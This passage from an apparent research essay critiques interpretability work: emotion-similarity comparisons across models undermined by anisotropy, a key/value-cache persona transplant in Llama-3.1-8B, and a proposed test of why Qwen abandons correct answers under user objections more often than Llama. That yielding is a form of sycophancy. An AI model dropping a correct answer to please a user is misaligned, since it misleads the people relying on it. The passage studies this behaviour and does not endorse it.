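The comparison stops working when a model's states all point in almost exactly the same direction, as they do in the base version of Gemma-3 1B. Jeong measured anisotropy as the average cosine between a model's states for 20 short neutral sentences, and for base Gemma it was 0.997. Its emotion RDM correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with those of the other eleven models, including 0.19 with that of its own instruction-tuned version.

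Jeong warns against concluding that Gemma represents emotions differently, because noise may dominate its RDM. He first tried to correct for this by subtracting a baseline based on each model's anisotropy $\alpha$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its distances:

$$D' = \frac{D - (1-\alpha)}{\sigma}$$

Subtracting one number from all of a model's distances and dividing the results by a positive number cannot change the correlation. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the distances, which stays the same. An ordinary (Pearson) correlation also stays the same, because the covariance and the product of the standard deviations change by the same factor. For example, subtracting 0.5 from Model 1's distances and doubling the results gives 0.36, 2.78 and 2.42. The pairs remain in the same order, and the gaps between them keep the same proportions.

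An effective correction must change the vectors before the cosines are calculated, for example by removing the directions that dominate the states. Jeong mentions this option but did not try it. He recommends reporting each model's anisotropy and treating results above about 0.95 as unreliable. By that rule, the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma are also unreliable, since its anisotropy is 0.982. Jeong calls this model borderline and takes its correlations of 0.53 to 0.63 with the larger models as a sign that post-training partly organised its representations of emotion.

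High anisotropy alone does not explain Gemma's low correlations, because Jeong subtracts the mean, which removes the direction that all the states share. The states may still differ in how far they extend along a few dominant directions that have little to do with emotion. The spread of the cosines is consistent with this. Cosines between random vectors with $d$ independent entries have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.03 for Gemma's 1,152 entries. The observed value is 0.333, which we would expect from vectors with only nine independent entries. Noise spread over many directions would instead make all pairs about equally distant, as *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows.

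The same figure makes it hard to accept Jeong's description of Gemma's emotion representation as "immature". He cites the large spread as evidence that the base model has barely separated the emotions, but elsewhere he defines a large spread as a sign that a model distinguishes them well. Gemma's numerical precision also failed from about layer 12 onwards, although he took its vectors from layer 9.

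### Moving a persona through the key/value cache

A study of a single model also shows that a similarity score may not predict behaviour. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B two personas, a terse emergency nurse and an anxious beginner programmer called Priya. Both had to explain why a user's sourdough starter had died.

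While the model wrote as the nurse, Sun and colleagues overwrote the key/value cache in some layers, at every step, with the cache from a separate run in which it wrote as Priya. They measured alignment as the cosine between the resulting value vectors and Priya's, minus the cosine with the nurse's. To measure behaviour, they counted phrases typical of Priya, such as "um" and "oh no", and calculated the ratio of distinct words to total words, which is low when the text is repetitive. They also measured how far the state at layer 28 moved towards Priya; negative values mean it stayed closer to the nurse.

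| Layers replaced | Alignment in those layers | Priya's phrases per 100 words | Different words as a share of all words | Shift at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.91 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −1.4 |
| 9–20 | 0.89 | 15.5 | 0.77 | +3.8 |
| 21–31 | 0.84 | 10.5 | 0.39 | +4.1 |
| All | 0.87–0.94 | 24.8 | 0.65 | +4.0 |

Alignment was similar in all three bands, but only the middle band transferred Priya's style without much repetition. Replacing the early layers had almost no effect on the text, and replacing the late ones made it highly repetitive.

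Sun and colleagues note in their limitations that the similar alignment scores are less surprising than they look. After the replacement, the vectors are Priya's own, so their cosine with hers is 1 by construction. A score of 0.91 therefore means only that Priya's and the nurse's vectors had a cosine of about 0.09 in those layers, and it could not have been used to tell whether the replacement worked.

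The state at layer 28 gives a fairer comparison. Replacing the early layers left it on the nurse's side, which agrees with the text. Replacing the middle layers, the late layers or all layers moved it by nearly the same amount, but the resulting texts differed in how repetitive they were. This is better evidence that similar states can go with different output, though only for repetition, since Priya's phrases appeared after all three interventions.

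The transplanted cache also contains traces of the words Priya had already written. In a control, Sun and colleagues computed both caches from the same sequence of words, so that only the persona instructions differed. The state at layer 28 still moved towards Priya when they replaced the middle or late layers. But the advantage of replacing the middle band over replacing all layers nearly disappeared. The share of different words was 0.60 for the middle band and 0.57 for all layers.

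These results come from one model, one pair of personas and one question, with ten replies of at most 50 tokens per condition. Many of Priya's phrases are hesitations, so text that is breaking down may score as more like her.

The persona could be transferred at layers 9 to 20 of 32, which cover the relative depths at which Jeong took his emotion vectors. This is the most useful finding for comparing Qwen and Llama. Jeong lists persona conditioning among the later processes that might explain their difference in yielding, but in Llama-3.1-8B at least, the information that sets a persona's style is already available to attention at those depths.

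### What a decisive test would measure

A decisive test would ask both models the same several hundred factual questions, keep those that both answer correctly, and then add the same user objections. It would record whether each model changes its answer and the logit margin between the correct answer and the one the user proposes. Patching within each model could then identify which states carry the effect of the objection, at which positions and from which layer.

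Measuring the same variable in both models would not be enough to locate the difference between them, because the variable's scale is arbitrary. In the margin $gx + b$ from the counting example, let $x$ now be the strength of the user's influence at a middle layer and $g$ the weight that later layers give it. Doubling $x$ and halving $g$ leaves the margin unchanged. Within one model, both conditions share a scale, but between models we could describe the same difference as a stronger representation or as a more sensitive readout.

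Exchanging states between the models would address the question more directly. Researchers could train a map from Llama's middle-layer states to Qwen's on texts without pushback, feed the translated states into Qwen's later layers, and then do the reverse. With the reported flip rates, the two accounts would predict these results:

| Middle-layer states | Later layers | Flip rate if the difference is in the states | Flip rate if it is in the later layers |
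|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen | Llama | 80% | 20% |
| Llama | Qwen | 20% | 80% |
| Llama | Llama | 20% | 20% |

If both mixed combinations gave intermediate rates, both stages would probably contribute. The exchange would have to include the states at all positions, which is difficult for Qwen and Llama because they split text into different tokens. The combined models would also have to answer the questions correctly without pushback; otherwise, a failure under pushback could come from a bad translation.

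The map may also lose the variable that controls yielding if its training texts never involve disagreement. Including disagreement may teach the map to convert Llama's version of that variable into Qwen's, erasing the difference that the test is meant to detect. Researchers would need to check that mild and strong objections can still be told apart in the translated states, without training the map to reproduce either model's final answers.

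Comparing two checkpoints of one model avoids most of these difficulties, since they use the same tokens and largely the same coordinates. Llama 3.1 and 3.3 at 70 billion parameters are one candidate pair. Another, which needs less compute, is the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The emotion RDMs of these two versions correlate at 0.95, and Jeong's *MTI* reports flip rates of 0 for the base version and 0.50 for the instruction-tuned version. The difference in flip rates needs checking first, because Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models usually give in at least as often as instruction-tuned ones. The base version also did badly on several of *MTI*'s other tests, so its score of 0 may only mean that the keyword search did not detect a clear change of position.
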